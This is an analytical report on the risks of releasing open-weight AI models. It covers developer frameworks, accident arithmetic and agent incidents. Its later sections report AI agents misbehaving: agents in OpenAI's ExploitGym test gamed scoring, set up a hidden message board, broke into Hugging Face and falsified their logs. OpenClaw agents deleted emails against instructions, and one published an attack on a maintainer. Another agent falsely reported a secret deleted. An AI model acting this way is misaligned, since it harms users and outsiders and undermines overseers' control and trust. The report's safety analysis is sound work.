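Meta's framework requires additional tests before an open release. Testers must assume that attackers can retrain the model, and must train it in dangerous subjects themselves to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. OpenAI did broadly the same with gpt-oss. The cybersecurity section of Meta's framework repeats the requirement, but the loss-of-control section has no extra step for open weights. Meta considers loss of control about equally likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. However, a test of whether a model can evade Meta's monitors suits a model on Meta's servers better than a downloaded one, whose operator may have no monitor.

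Meta's release report, which it calls a preparedness report, contains the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for deploying. If Meta opens a previously closed model, it has to update the report promptly, because an open release gives users more ways to use and change the model. A prompt update could still come after the weights are out, too late for an unfavourable result to stop the release.

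Meta soon had a chance to apply this rule. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026), dated October 15, announced the release of the weights of a model for coding and agentic work. The model is probably an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, since the file name of the announcement's artwork includes "muse-spark-1-2". *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports Meta's statement that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of the company's risk framework. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed, and that the company's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as reasons.

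Meta's statement about the thresholds could mean either that Muse Spark Open posed a moderate risk or less before any safeguards, or that the safeguards brought the risk down to that level. The difference hardly matters for a closed model whose safeguards work, but users of an open model can train the safeguards away. If the model needed them to keep its risk at moderate or below, whether it stays there depends on how well they survive fine-tuning. The preparedness report is the right place to clarify which meaning is correct, and to show how the model did on the loss-of-control tests that the framework promises.

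### Thinking Machines has Inkling tested for scheming

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, described actual tests for loss of control in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains how the company assessed two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its own staff tested them for dangerous knowledge and for misuse, including misuse of the models as agents. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

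- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, for example people at risk of suicide or with eating disorders.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate), evaluation awareness (recognising a test) and sabotage.

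This coverage goes well beyond misuse. It includes accidents, such as a chatbot making a suicidal person's crisis worse, and misalignment, which Apollo's tests looked for directly.

Thinking Machines then compared the results with existing open models. It reports that the outside testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what those models already allowed and, where relevant, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than theirs. It gives one verdict for all four organisations and publishes no scores from Apollo. The verdict is hard to interpret for scheming, because a tendency to scheme is neither a capability nor a safeguard. Inkling may have shown no such tendency, or about as much as other open models, which would not make it safe.

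Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with hacking or with the weapons that FAR.AI had examined, and remained comparable to existing open models. The company describes testing them only for dangerous knowledge and skills, so it could have missed an unwanted tendency that appeared after fine-tuning.

Thinking Machines regards the comparison with existing models as insufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It calls its approach a high-level framework and has promised a more detailed one, including conditions for stopping a release. The July assessment covers only the first generation of Inkling models, but Amazon's comparison for the launch of Ergo already includes a newer one, Inkling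 2 Small.

### What Concordia AI and Z.AI include and leave out

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026, is the only one of these documents to list accidents as a separate category. It covers the two accident risks already mentioned, harmless fine-tuning that weakens safeguards and flaws that spread from a shared base model. Examples of these flaws include a model's ability to game the monitoring of its behaviour after deployment, which could equally count as misalignment.

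Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risk off the list because "there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates these" relative to closed release. They will add both if such evidence appears. Meta similarly believes that loss of control is about as likely whatever the form of release, but it tests for it anyway because it assesses how dangerous a model is, while Tse and colleagues assess what opening the weights changes.

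They still address loss of control through the "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, that they adopt from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The other red lines are cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, and large-scale manipulation. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend or postpone its release. A developer that follows the framework could therefore withhold a model because of loss of control, even though the framework's own list of risks omits it.

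This makes more sense if one reads the documents together, as Tse and colleagues intend. The older framework covers the dangers of advanced models in general, and the new one covers what changes when the weights are public. But a developer that used only the new list might never run the tests that would show whether its model had crossed the red line for loss of control.

The thresholds can cover unintended harm. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh together the setting in which people use the model, the possible sources of harm, the abilities that make the harm possible, and society's capacity to withstand it. Their sources of harm include misaligned models and human error as well as attackers. Because an open model may end up in almost any setting, they want lower limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to assess the strongest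 version that a well-resourced user could make, and to allow a full open release only if the risk from such modified versions is acceptable too.

Open-weight developers measure marginal risk against existing tools and closed models, and use the comparison to decide how much testing a release needs. An open model that surpasses the closed frontier needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One well below the frontier needs only a simplified evaluation. This is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker may already have access to something better. It is harder to justify for an agent that a firm runs on its own server, because the agent can damage the firm's files whether or not a stronger closed model exists.

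Their example of a careful release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, from August 2026. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. It then widened access, offered the model through its own service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. Each stage gave the company a chance to stop while it still controlled the model. Z.AI helped write this account, which does not describe the tests or their results. The release came three months before the framework, so it does not show how the company will apply the new rules.

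The table below compares the documents that describe their coverage in most detail. They include frameworks, which state what a developer should test, and release studies, which report what a developer tested.

| Developer | Date | Type | Risks covered | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 1.1 | February 2025 | Framework | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Existing tools and resources |
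| Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI | August 2025 | Release study | Biological and cyber misuse | OpenAI's o3 and existing open models, plus the High danger level |
| Meta, version 2 | April 2026 | Framework | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; loss of control | Tools without general-purpose AI; also similar models |
| Thinking Machines | July 2026 | Release study | Misuse; harm to vulnerable users; scheming, evaluation awareness and sabotage | Existing open models |
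| Tse and colleagues for Concordia AI and Z.AI | November 2026 | Framework | Misuse and accidents; red lines also include loss of control | Existing tools and closed models |

### Other leading developers

Amazon has had a policy, the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, since the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It covers severe risks that are unique to frontier models as they grow in size and capability. Under the framework, Amazon tested its closed Nova Premier model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive hacking and for automated AI research. Automated research bears on loss of control, since Meta treats rapid automated research as one way a developer could lose the ability to evaluate its models. Amazon was still using the framework in January 2026, when Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) applied it to another closed model in *Evaluating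 Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

These evaluations are a poor guide to Ergo. A company that assesses a closed model can count on its own safeguards and monitoring, but anyone can now retrain Ergo and run it where Amazon can't monitor it. An assessment of Ergo would need at least the kind of malicious fine-tuning that OpenAI carried out. It would also need to test how the model behaves when working alone, because Amazon promotes it for long, multi-step tasks without human input.

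In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies for frontier models. Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and NVIDIA were among them, but Moonshot, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not. The count is a year old and predates Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any of the last four may have adopted a policy since.

A developer can also examine a model's safety without having a general policy. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 paper in *Nature*, and Tse and colleagues cite it when they recommend peer review. Conversely, NVIDIA's place on METR's list does not show what the company tested before releasing Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the open-weight models in Amazon's comparison.

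## Why "no worse than existing models" means less for accidents

Developers often justify an open release by arguing that people can already download a comparable model, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling. This argument works fairly well for misuse but much less well for accidents.

A fraudster who switches to an equally good model will write no better emails, so that model adds little risk unless it is cheaper or easier to use. But the number of accidents depends on how many agents are running and how often each one fails. If one agent deletes a firm's files, another agent can still delete a different firm's.

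Misuse and accidents differ here only in degree. Fraud also grows with the number of fraudsters, and an exact duplicate of an existing model, at the same price, would probably attract few new users of any kind. But developers rarely release exact duplicates. A model that is better at bookkeeping but no better at hacking does not increase what attackers can do, yet it may give thousands of firms their first reason to run an agent.

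### How a safer model can cause more accidents

Let N₀ be the number of agents running before a release, whatever model they use, and r₀ the average number of accidents per agent each month. Let N₁ and r₁ be the same quantities after the release. Then:

change in expected accidents = N₁ × r₁ − N₀ × r₀

This is the earlier subtraction, R₁ − R₀, with each side split into exposure and a rate. "No worse than existing models" is at best a claim about the rate.

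In a hypothetical example, firms run 10,000 agents on an existing open model, and each month there are 2 accidents per 1,000 agents, or 20 in all. A developer then releases the weights of a model with half the accident rate. The new model is so useful that firms switch to it entirely and increase the number of agents to 40,000. At 1 accident per 1,000 agents, the monthly total doubles to 40, even though the new model is safer.

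The developer could instead have offered the new model only as a closed service. Suppose that the provider's monitoring would prevent half the accidents. If the service also attracted 40,000 agents, there would be 20 accidents a month, and opening the weights would add 20 more. But some firms will not send their data to an outside company, so the service might attract only 20,000 agents and have 10 accidents a month. Opening the weights would then add 30, of which 10 come from losing the provider's monitoring and 20 from agents that would not otherwise be running.

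That last comparison assumes nobody still uses the old model. If the 10,000 original agents stay on it because their owners insist on self-hosting, they still have 20 accidents a month. The closed release then leaves 30 accidents in total, and the open release adds only 10.

| Baseline | Accidents at the baseline | Accidents after the open release | Added by the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new model; 10,000 agents on the old one | 20 | 40 | 20 |
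| Closed service with 40,000 agents | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Closed service with 20,000 agents; nobody uses the old model | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Closed service with 20,000 agents; 10,000 more stay on the old model | 30 | 40 | 10 |

The open release is the same in every row. A developer deciding whether to release the model at all needs the first row. A developer choosing between an open and a closed release needs one of the other rows, depending on what users would do without the weights.

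The release may still be justified even if it leads to more accidents. In the example, four times as many agents are doing useful work, and each owner faces half the old risk. If the owners bear the damage themselves, they have presumably decided that the work is worth it. The case for release is weaker when an agent harms outsiders, such as customers whose records disappear, because they did not make that choice.

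### Whether new models replace old ones

A release can also reduce accidents if people use the new model in place of a worse one. Let n be the number of agents on the new model and d the share of them that replaced an agent on an old model. The change in accidents is n × (new rate − d × old rate). In the first row of the table, d is a quarter because 10,000 of the 40,000 agents are replacements. A model with half the old accident rate lowers the total only if more than half of its agents are replacements. A model with the same rate as the old one can't lower the total unless each new agent replaces several old ones.

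Some evidence on displacement comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models and publishes how many tokens (short pieces of text) each one processes. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, looked at three closed models released early that year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor clearly fell, but use of other companies' models did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught on quickly, without any obvious drop in the use of comparable models. The two Gemini models seem to have displaced almost no existing use, although the whole platform was growing at the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro was free at first. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same mixed pattern in a larger study that added data from Microsoft's cloud service.

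Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that use of open models on OpenRouter jumped around major releases and that the gains lasted. It is unclear how much of this use would otherwise have gone to older models.

Market share is a poor guide to how much newer models displace older ones. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer rivals. But the platform's revenue grows about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale after that year earns about as much as before. Since prices seldom change, people are probably using it about as much too. However, OpenRouter has grown unusually fast. If its revenue had grown only as fast as that of the largest developers, the old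 model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%, so displacement may be greater elsewhere.

Self-hosted models may also linger. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 293 days of internet scans, which found 175,108 machines using a program called Ollama to offer open models to anyone who connected. The average number of models on a machine rose from three to four during the study, which suggests that owners added new models faster than they deleted old ones. But an old model that nobody runs causes no accidents, so the count of stored models overstates the exposure.

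Energy economists call it rebound when a more efficient machine leads people to use it more, and backfire when the extra use outweighs the saving. A release backfires in the same way if the number of agents grows by a larger factor than the accident rate falls.

The effect of cheaper models on use depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one for a given model from a given provider. Part of that increase comes from customers switching providers, so total use must respond less, and the researchers see little scope for a runaway rebound. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites estimates for cloud computing from about 0.5 to 1.2. If an elasticity of even 0.5 held for a tenfold price cut, use would roughly triple, which would more than cancel a halved accident rate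 per use.

That extrapolation is crude, and a new open model often competes with open models that are already cheap. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured intelligence but still handled under 30% of tokens, so price is evidently not the only limit on their use. A new model may increase exposure more by doing jobs that earlier ones could not than by being cheaper.

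### When people trust a model with more

Counting agents also misses changes in what people let each one do. People who feel safer tend to take more risks, which is called risk compensation. Anthropic describes something similar in its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for the closed model Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered it the best-aligned model it had released, but thought it likely also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. As the model proved reliable, Anthropic's staff often gave it broader permissions and checked on it less. The model acted recklessly less often than earlier models, but tended to do more damage when it did.

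On tests that isolated its tendencies, Mythos Preview looked safer than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so it would have passed a "no worse than existing models" test of those tendencies. This is one company's judgement, based largely on its own use. It is also hard to say how much of the added autonomy came from trust and how much from the model's ability to do harder work. Either way, analysts would measure exposure better by counting hours of unsupervised work, giving more weight to agents that could do serious damage. They would also need to record how severe the accidents were.

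### One flaw in every copy

Two releases can have the same expected number of accidents but very different chances of many happening at once. Suppose again that 40,000 agents each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident every month. If the accidents are independent, most months will have between 30 and 50. Now suppose the agents share a flaw that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of being triggered and causing an accident in every copy. The expected number is still 40 a month, but almost every month has no accidents and about one month in 1,000 has 40,000.

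The subtraction gives the same answer for independent accidents and a shared flaw, although the shared flaw is probably worse. Technicians can restore 40 firms' files in a month, but not 40,000 firms' files at once. People can also estimate roughly how often the model fails from the first month of independent accidents, while a shared flaw might cause no incidents for years.

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure, which the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each fails once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. If a shared design flaw causes every failure, both pumps fail together once in a thousand attempts, and the second pump doesn't help. The American regulator, the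 NRC, reports that a greater potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to a fault's seriousness. A firm that uses one copy of a model to check another has the same problem as the plant. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same inputs.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much correlation matters. They study agents that trade in a financial market, and split each agent's trades into a part that corrects a wrong price and a remainder. If σ² is the variance of one agent's remainder and ρ the average correlation between agents, then the variance of the average remainder across N agents is:

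(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, because independent deviations cancel out, but the second does not. When the researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. More capable models were also more strongly correlated, whether or not they came from the same company.

Correlation can help as well as harm. In simulated markets where the agents had accurate information, prices came closer to the true value as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every agent received commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the error came from following instructions. The result still shows how one bad input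 can mislead every agent at once.

Many of the machines that run open models run similar ones. SentinelLABS found that the same three families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, led on every measure it used, and that 48% of the machines had models in the same compressed format. A flaw in that format could affect many of them together. Nearly half of the machines also advertised the ability to use tools, so a failure could do more than produce bad text. Use on OpenRouter is more varied. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 no open model consistently handled more than about a quarter of the open-model tokens there. Models with different names may still share flaws, however. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that when developers train a small model to imitate a large one, the small model can inherit the large one's defects.

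Other researchers doubt that uniformity is always bad. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, such as hiring, makes it more likely that the same people are rejected everywhere. Their doubts apply less directly to software failures. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measurement of excess correlation depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. This does apply to software failures, since two agents may fail together because they share a flaw or simply because the task was hard.

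### What survives, and the data it needs

Comparing a new model with existing ones still helps estimate its accident rate. "No worse than existing models" is enough to conclude that a release adds little accident risk if the release mainly replaces models that fail at least as often, does not lead people to give agents riskier work, and does not expose many more agents to the same flaw. A minor update that existing users install might meet these conditions. The reasoning fails when an analyst infers little added danger overall from equal danger per agent without checking them.

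Developers do not know how often agents fail in ordinary use, and self-hosting hides how many are running, but an analyst can still tell whether accidents will rise or fall. The analyst needs only the ratio of the new accident rate to the old one and the share of new agents that replace old ones. Testers can estimate the ratio by giving both models the same tasks, tools and permissions, though the results will mislead if people then trust the new model with more than they trusted the old one. Hosting companies could estimate displacement by following the same customers before and after a release. For self-hosted agents, researchers would have to ask firms what they stopped using. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one download may serve thousands of agents or none.

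To estimate how many accidents a release adds, the analyst also needs incident reports and a count of the agents that could have had incidents. To judge how dangerous a shared flaw is, the analyst needs to know how many agents depend on each base model and format, and how quickly the agents' owners install fixes.

A developer that lacks most of this can still publish a break-even point. If its new model has half as many accidents per agent as the models it replaces, and they are equally severe, the total number of accidents will fall only if the number of agents less than doubles. The developer can then explain why it expects growth to stay below that level, and outsiders can check the forecast once the model is in use.

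## Accidents with agents run on self-hosted open models

A firm that runs an open model itself gives up whatever protection a closed model's provider would have offered. The amount of protection lost depends on what providers can do when an agent goes wrong and whether they do it in time.

### What a provider can do

A provider handles every request its customers send to the model, so it can monitor them for signs of trouble. It can also limit what the model does, suspend an account, patch the model for everyone at once, keep logs, and notify people who may have been harmed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes a quick repair from April 2025, when OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not have done that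 with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

Central control is also why the faulty GPT-4o update reached everyone at once. A firm with its own copy of a model keeps the version it has tested until it decides to switch.

Providers see only part of an agent's work, because the agent often acts on the customer's own computer even when the model runs elsewhere. The provider sees the text that goes into and comes out of the model, but may not know that the folder the agent is about to delete is the customer's only copy.

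| Control | Closed model on a provider's service | Self-hosted open model | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Provider can read requests and replies | Developer sees nothing | Operator, agent software |
| Limit | Provider can cap use and block some requests | Limits depend on the operator's settings | Operator, agent software |
| Suspend | Provider can close the account | Only whoever controls the hardware can stop the model | Operator, cloud host |
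| Patch | One change reaches every user | Each operator has to install the fix | Developer or model hub publishes it, operator installs it |
| Keep logs | Provider can store a record outside the customer's machine | Records exist only if the operator keeps them | Operator, agent software |
| Notify | Provider can contact its customers | Developer may not know who the users are | Model hub, agent software, operator |

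Most of these jobs fall to the operator, who may be the person least prepared for them. A cloud host can switch off a rented machine and knows who pays for it, but does not normally know what a model on that machine is doing. A hub such as Hugging Face can take down a faulty model and post a warning, but it cannot remove copies from people's own hardware. The maker of the agent software is probably in the best position of the four, because its code passes the model's commands to the computer. It can make the agent ask before deleting anything, whichever model the customer has chosen.

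Some safeguards that are useless against an attacker could still prevent accidents. *Open Technical Problems* observes that a developer can release filters together with an open model, but that users can trivially disable them. An attacker will do so, but a firm that wants to protect its files has no reason to unless the filters interfere with its work. Good default settings could therefore prevent many accidents.

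### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had nearly all of these controls over a group of agents it was testing, but used them too late. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, though the agents themselves ran on closed ones. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and left off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat, found a way to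 leave one another messages, got onto the internet and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR staff members and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that they were looking for the answers. OpenAI was the developer and the operator, and it intended none of this, so the break-in was an accident as well as evidence of misalignment.

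The attack is better described as one very large accident than as 700 separate ones, because the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined in. An average accident rate hides this kind of correlated failure. METR's figures are estimates. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their remit excluded events before June 26 and after July 13.

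OpenAI had several chances to step in. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that there was no need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded the internal service they had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders who handled that outage did not know the message board's significance.

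OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Both estimates come from tests run afterward, when OpenAI knew what to look for, but they suggest that a customer's agents would have been much less likely to do the same.

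Hugging Face ended the attack on its systems by cutting off the agents' access on July 13, and it announced a breach on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until July 19, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal networks. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. A victim can block an intruder as Hugging Face did, whether the model behind the intrusion is open or closed.

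From then on, OpenAI's control over its closed models was valuable. OpenAI stopped the tests and notified Hugging Face. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models and locked away the weights, although it found and shut down one more version on July 29. It had kept detailed records, so METR's team could examine about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. A laboratory that ran the same test on a downloaded model could also stop its own agents and keep records, but it could not take the model away from anybody else.

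OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule requires someone on call, which a small firm may not have. The firm's logs may also be less reliable than it assumes. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but an operator would be wise to keep logs on a machine the agent cannot reach.

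The incident did not meet Bengio and colleagues' strict definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut the models down once it understood what was happening. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected open models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

### Open software does not mean an open model

Many other reports of runaway agents involve OpenClaw, a free program that runs on the user's computer and turns a language model into a personal assistant by connecting it to email, chat, files and a command line. The program's code is open, but the user chooses the model, which may well be closed. In that case the user hosts the agent software, while a provider hosts the model and the program reaches it over the internet.

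The best-known accident happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that OpenClaw deleted hundreds of her emails against her instructions. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says she had told the agent to confirm before acting, could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to her Mac mini.

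The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the executive calling the incident a "rookie mistake". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The newspaper links the failure to context compaction, in which agent software condenses a long conversation to fit within the amount of text a model can process, and can lose instructions as a result. It also reports that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages after an engineer, Chris Boyd, gave it access to his messages.

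The software's maker is responsible for compaction and the lack of a working stop command, and either could cause trouble with any model. Yue owned the computer, but the model may have run elsewhere. Her accident is therefore poor evidence about open weights, though it is good evidence about agents. The same is true of two other cases in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026). In one, a user asked OpenClaw to "organize" emails, and it classed many old ones as expired and deleted them. In the other, it misclassified current logs as expired and deleted them.

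Even with closed models, a provider may not see everything an agent does. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an 1,100-word attack on him, which he describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said they had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. They had supervised it with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and they left it running for six days after the attack.

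The maintainer puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the piece without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no autonomous agent. In the first case, the operator was reckless or negligent and the harm was an accident, while in the second, the operator misused the agent. The Shamblog also says that nobody could trace the agent to its operator, and that large AI companies' safety filters will not help with open models on personal computers.

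Agents run on closed models also have accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. According to Thibault Sottiaux, whom Willison quotes, this happened most often when users had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access without a sandbox or automatic review. He says the model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. OpenAI did not prevent these accidents, but it could compare the reports and find a common cause. With an open model, the same reports might be scattered among the developer, several hosting companies and the makers of different agent programs.

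### What happens when the model is known

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, did record which model each agent used. They set up six OpenClaw agents on rented virtual machines, gave them email accounts and a command line, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Four agents used the open-weight Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from Moonshot, and two used the closed Claude Opus 4.6.

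Ash, one of the Kimi agents, had promised to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. She asked it to delete the email containing the secret, but it had no tool for that. She approved a more drastic step, and Ash reset its owner's email setup, which the owner then had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's server. The Claude agents, Doug and Mira, also failed by running commands, transferring files and disclosing information for people who were not their owner, often without any clear reason.

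The study shows that agents on both kinds of model can fail badly, but it gives no basis for ranking them, because the researchers looked for failures without estimating how often they occur and gave different agents different tests. The study also did not compare hosting arrangements. Many people who use an open model pay a company to run it, and that company can monitor and suspend them much as a closed provider would.

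*WildClawBench* (2026) gave OpenClaw the same 60 tasks with each of five models. Of the 300 runs, 169 failed, meaning they scored below half marks. Most failures produced wrong or partial work. The cases where the agent delivered nothing were concentrated in runs with Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7. A failed task is not necessarily an accident, since an agent that delivers nothing may have done no damage. An agent that completes its task may also have deleted something along the way, so a benchmark for accidents would have to inspect the computer afterwards as well as the work.

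Accidents with self-hosted models are hard to count because the people who have them must report them themselves. A firm that loses only its own files usually has no duty to tell anybody and some reason to keep quiet. Yue's lost emails made the news largely because of her job. Suppose there are 1,000 accidents in a year. If operators recognise half of them as the agent's doing, one in fifty of those operators speaks publicly, and half of these name the model, there will be five usable reports. But 100 accidents would also produce five if one in five of those operators spoke publicly, with the other rates unchanged. A short list of known cases is therefore very weak evidence of how many accidents there are.

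Incident reporting also has gaps for closed models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. The public first learned of that breach from the victim. With a self-hosted agent, there may be no outside victim and no provider to receive complaints. To be useful for assessing open weights, an incident report should identify the agent software, the exact model (including any fine-tuning), who was running the model, and what permissions the agent had.

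### Fine-tuning that weakens a model by accident

Like the clinic that fine-tuned a model on its own notes, a self-hosting firm may erode its model's safety training without noticing. Qi and colleagues showed this effect in 2023. Fine-tuning services for closed models carry a similar risk, but the company selling the service can test the customer's version and refuse to run it, whereas a firm that fine-tunes its own copy has to think of testing it.

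The firm also has to choose the right test. Tests of safety training often count how many harmful requests a model refuses, but an agent that cleans up disk space may never receive a harmful request. The firm needs to know whether its agent still asks before deleting files and still stops when told to. A model could lose some of its refusals without losing these behaviors, or the reverse, so a refusal score is at best indirect evidence about accidents.

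OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found a more recent example of training with unwanted effects, though in a developer's own training rather than the fine-tuning of a released model. During one training run, agents probed for hidden files and evaluation code more and more often, and the training rewarded some of this cheating. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to get the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks such rewards may have contributed to the later break-ins. A firm that trains an open model on its own work and rewards it only for finishing could make the same mistake, with far fewer people looking at the results.

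The fault that causes an accident may have entered the model several steps earlier. Someone might fine-tune a released model, someone else might compress the result, and a firm in another country might download that version. *Open Technical Problems* warns that such supply chains make it harder to tell who is accountable. They also make the fault harder to repair, since whoever finds it may not know which other versions share it.

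### The six steps with a careless operator

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a strong model, and an analyst wants to know how the release would affect accidents at small firms. The analyst can take the firm whose agent deleted its backups as an example and still follow Kapoor and colleagues' six steps, with the firm's careless manager in place of the attacker.

The first step needs entirely new content, because the manager only wants to free some disk space. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) is a good starting point for listing the ways the agent could fail. It describes "harmful misoperation", in which an agent turns a vague or partly observed goal into irreversible actions that the user did not intend. The agent might overwrite the wrong files, send information to the wrong person, or misread the screen and carry out the wrong procedure. Such errors are more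 likely when the instruction is vague or the task has many stages that depend on one another. The manager's habits matter too, especially whether she reads the agent's requests for confirmation or approves them all.

Assessing existing risk still means finding out how often small firms already lose files through human error, faulty scripts or agents that use closed models. Older software is a poor guide to how agents will fail, because its users typically confirm one action at a time, while an agent may carry out a long series of actions based on one misunderstanding.

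Assessing existing defences also requires only a new list, with offline backups, restricted permissions, sandboxes and an undo command replacing spam filters and criminal law. The analyst should count a defence only if firms use it. OpenAI had a monitoring system but did not run it on ExploitGym, and most of the Codex users who lost their files had been working without the sandbox.

In the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, the analyst still makes a comparison but can no longer argue that people already have an equally good tool. The analyst has to estimate both the number of agents and the accident rate. A closed model's provider would probably not have saved the backups, because the deletion may take seconds and can look like ordinary housekeeping, so self-hosting adds little risk per agent for that accident. It adds more when an agent has internet access and passwords and can keep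 harming strangers for days, because a provider would have time to notice the pattern, close the account and identify the customer.

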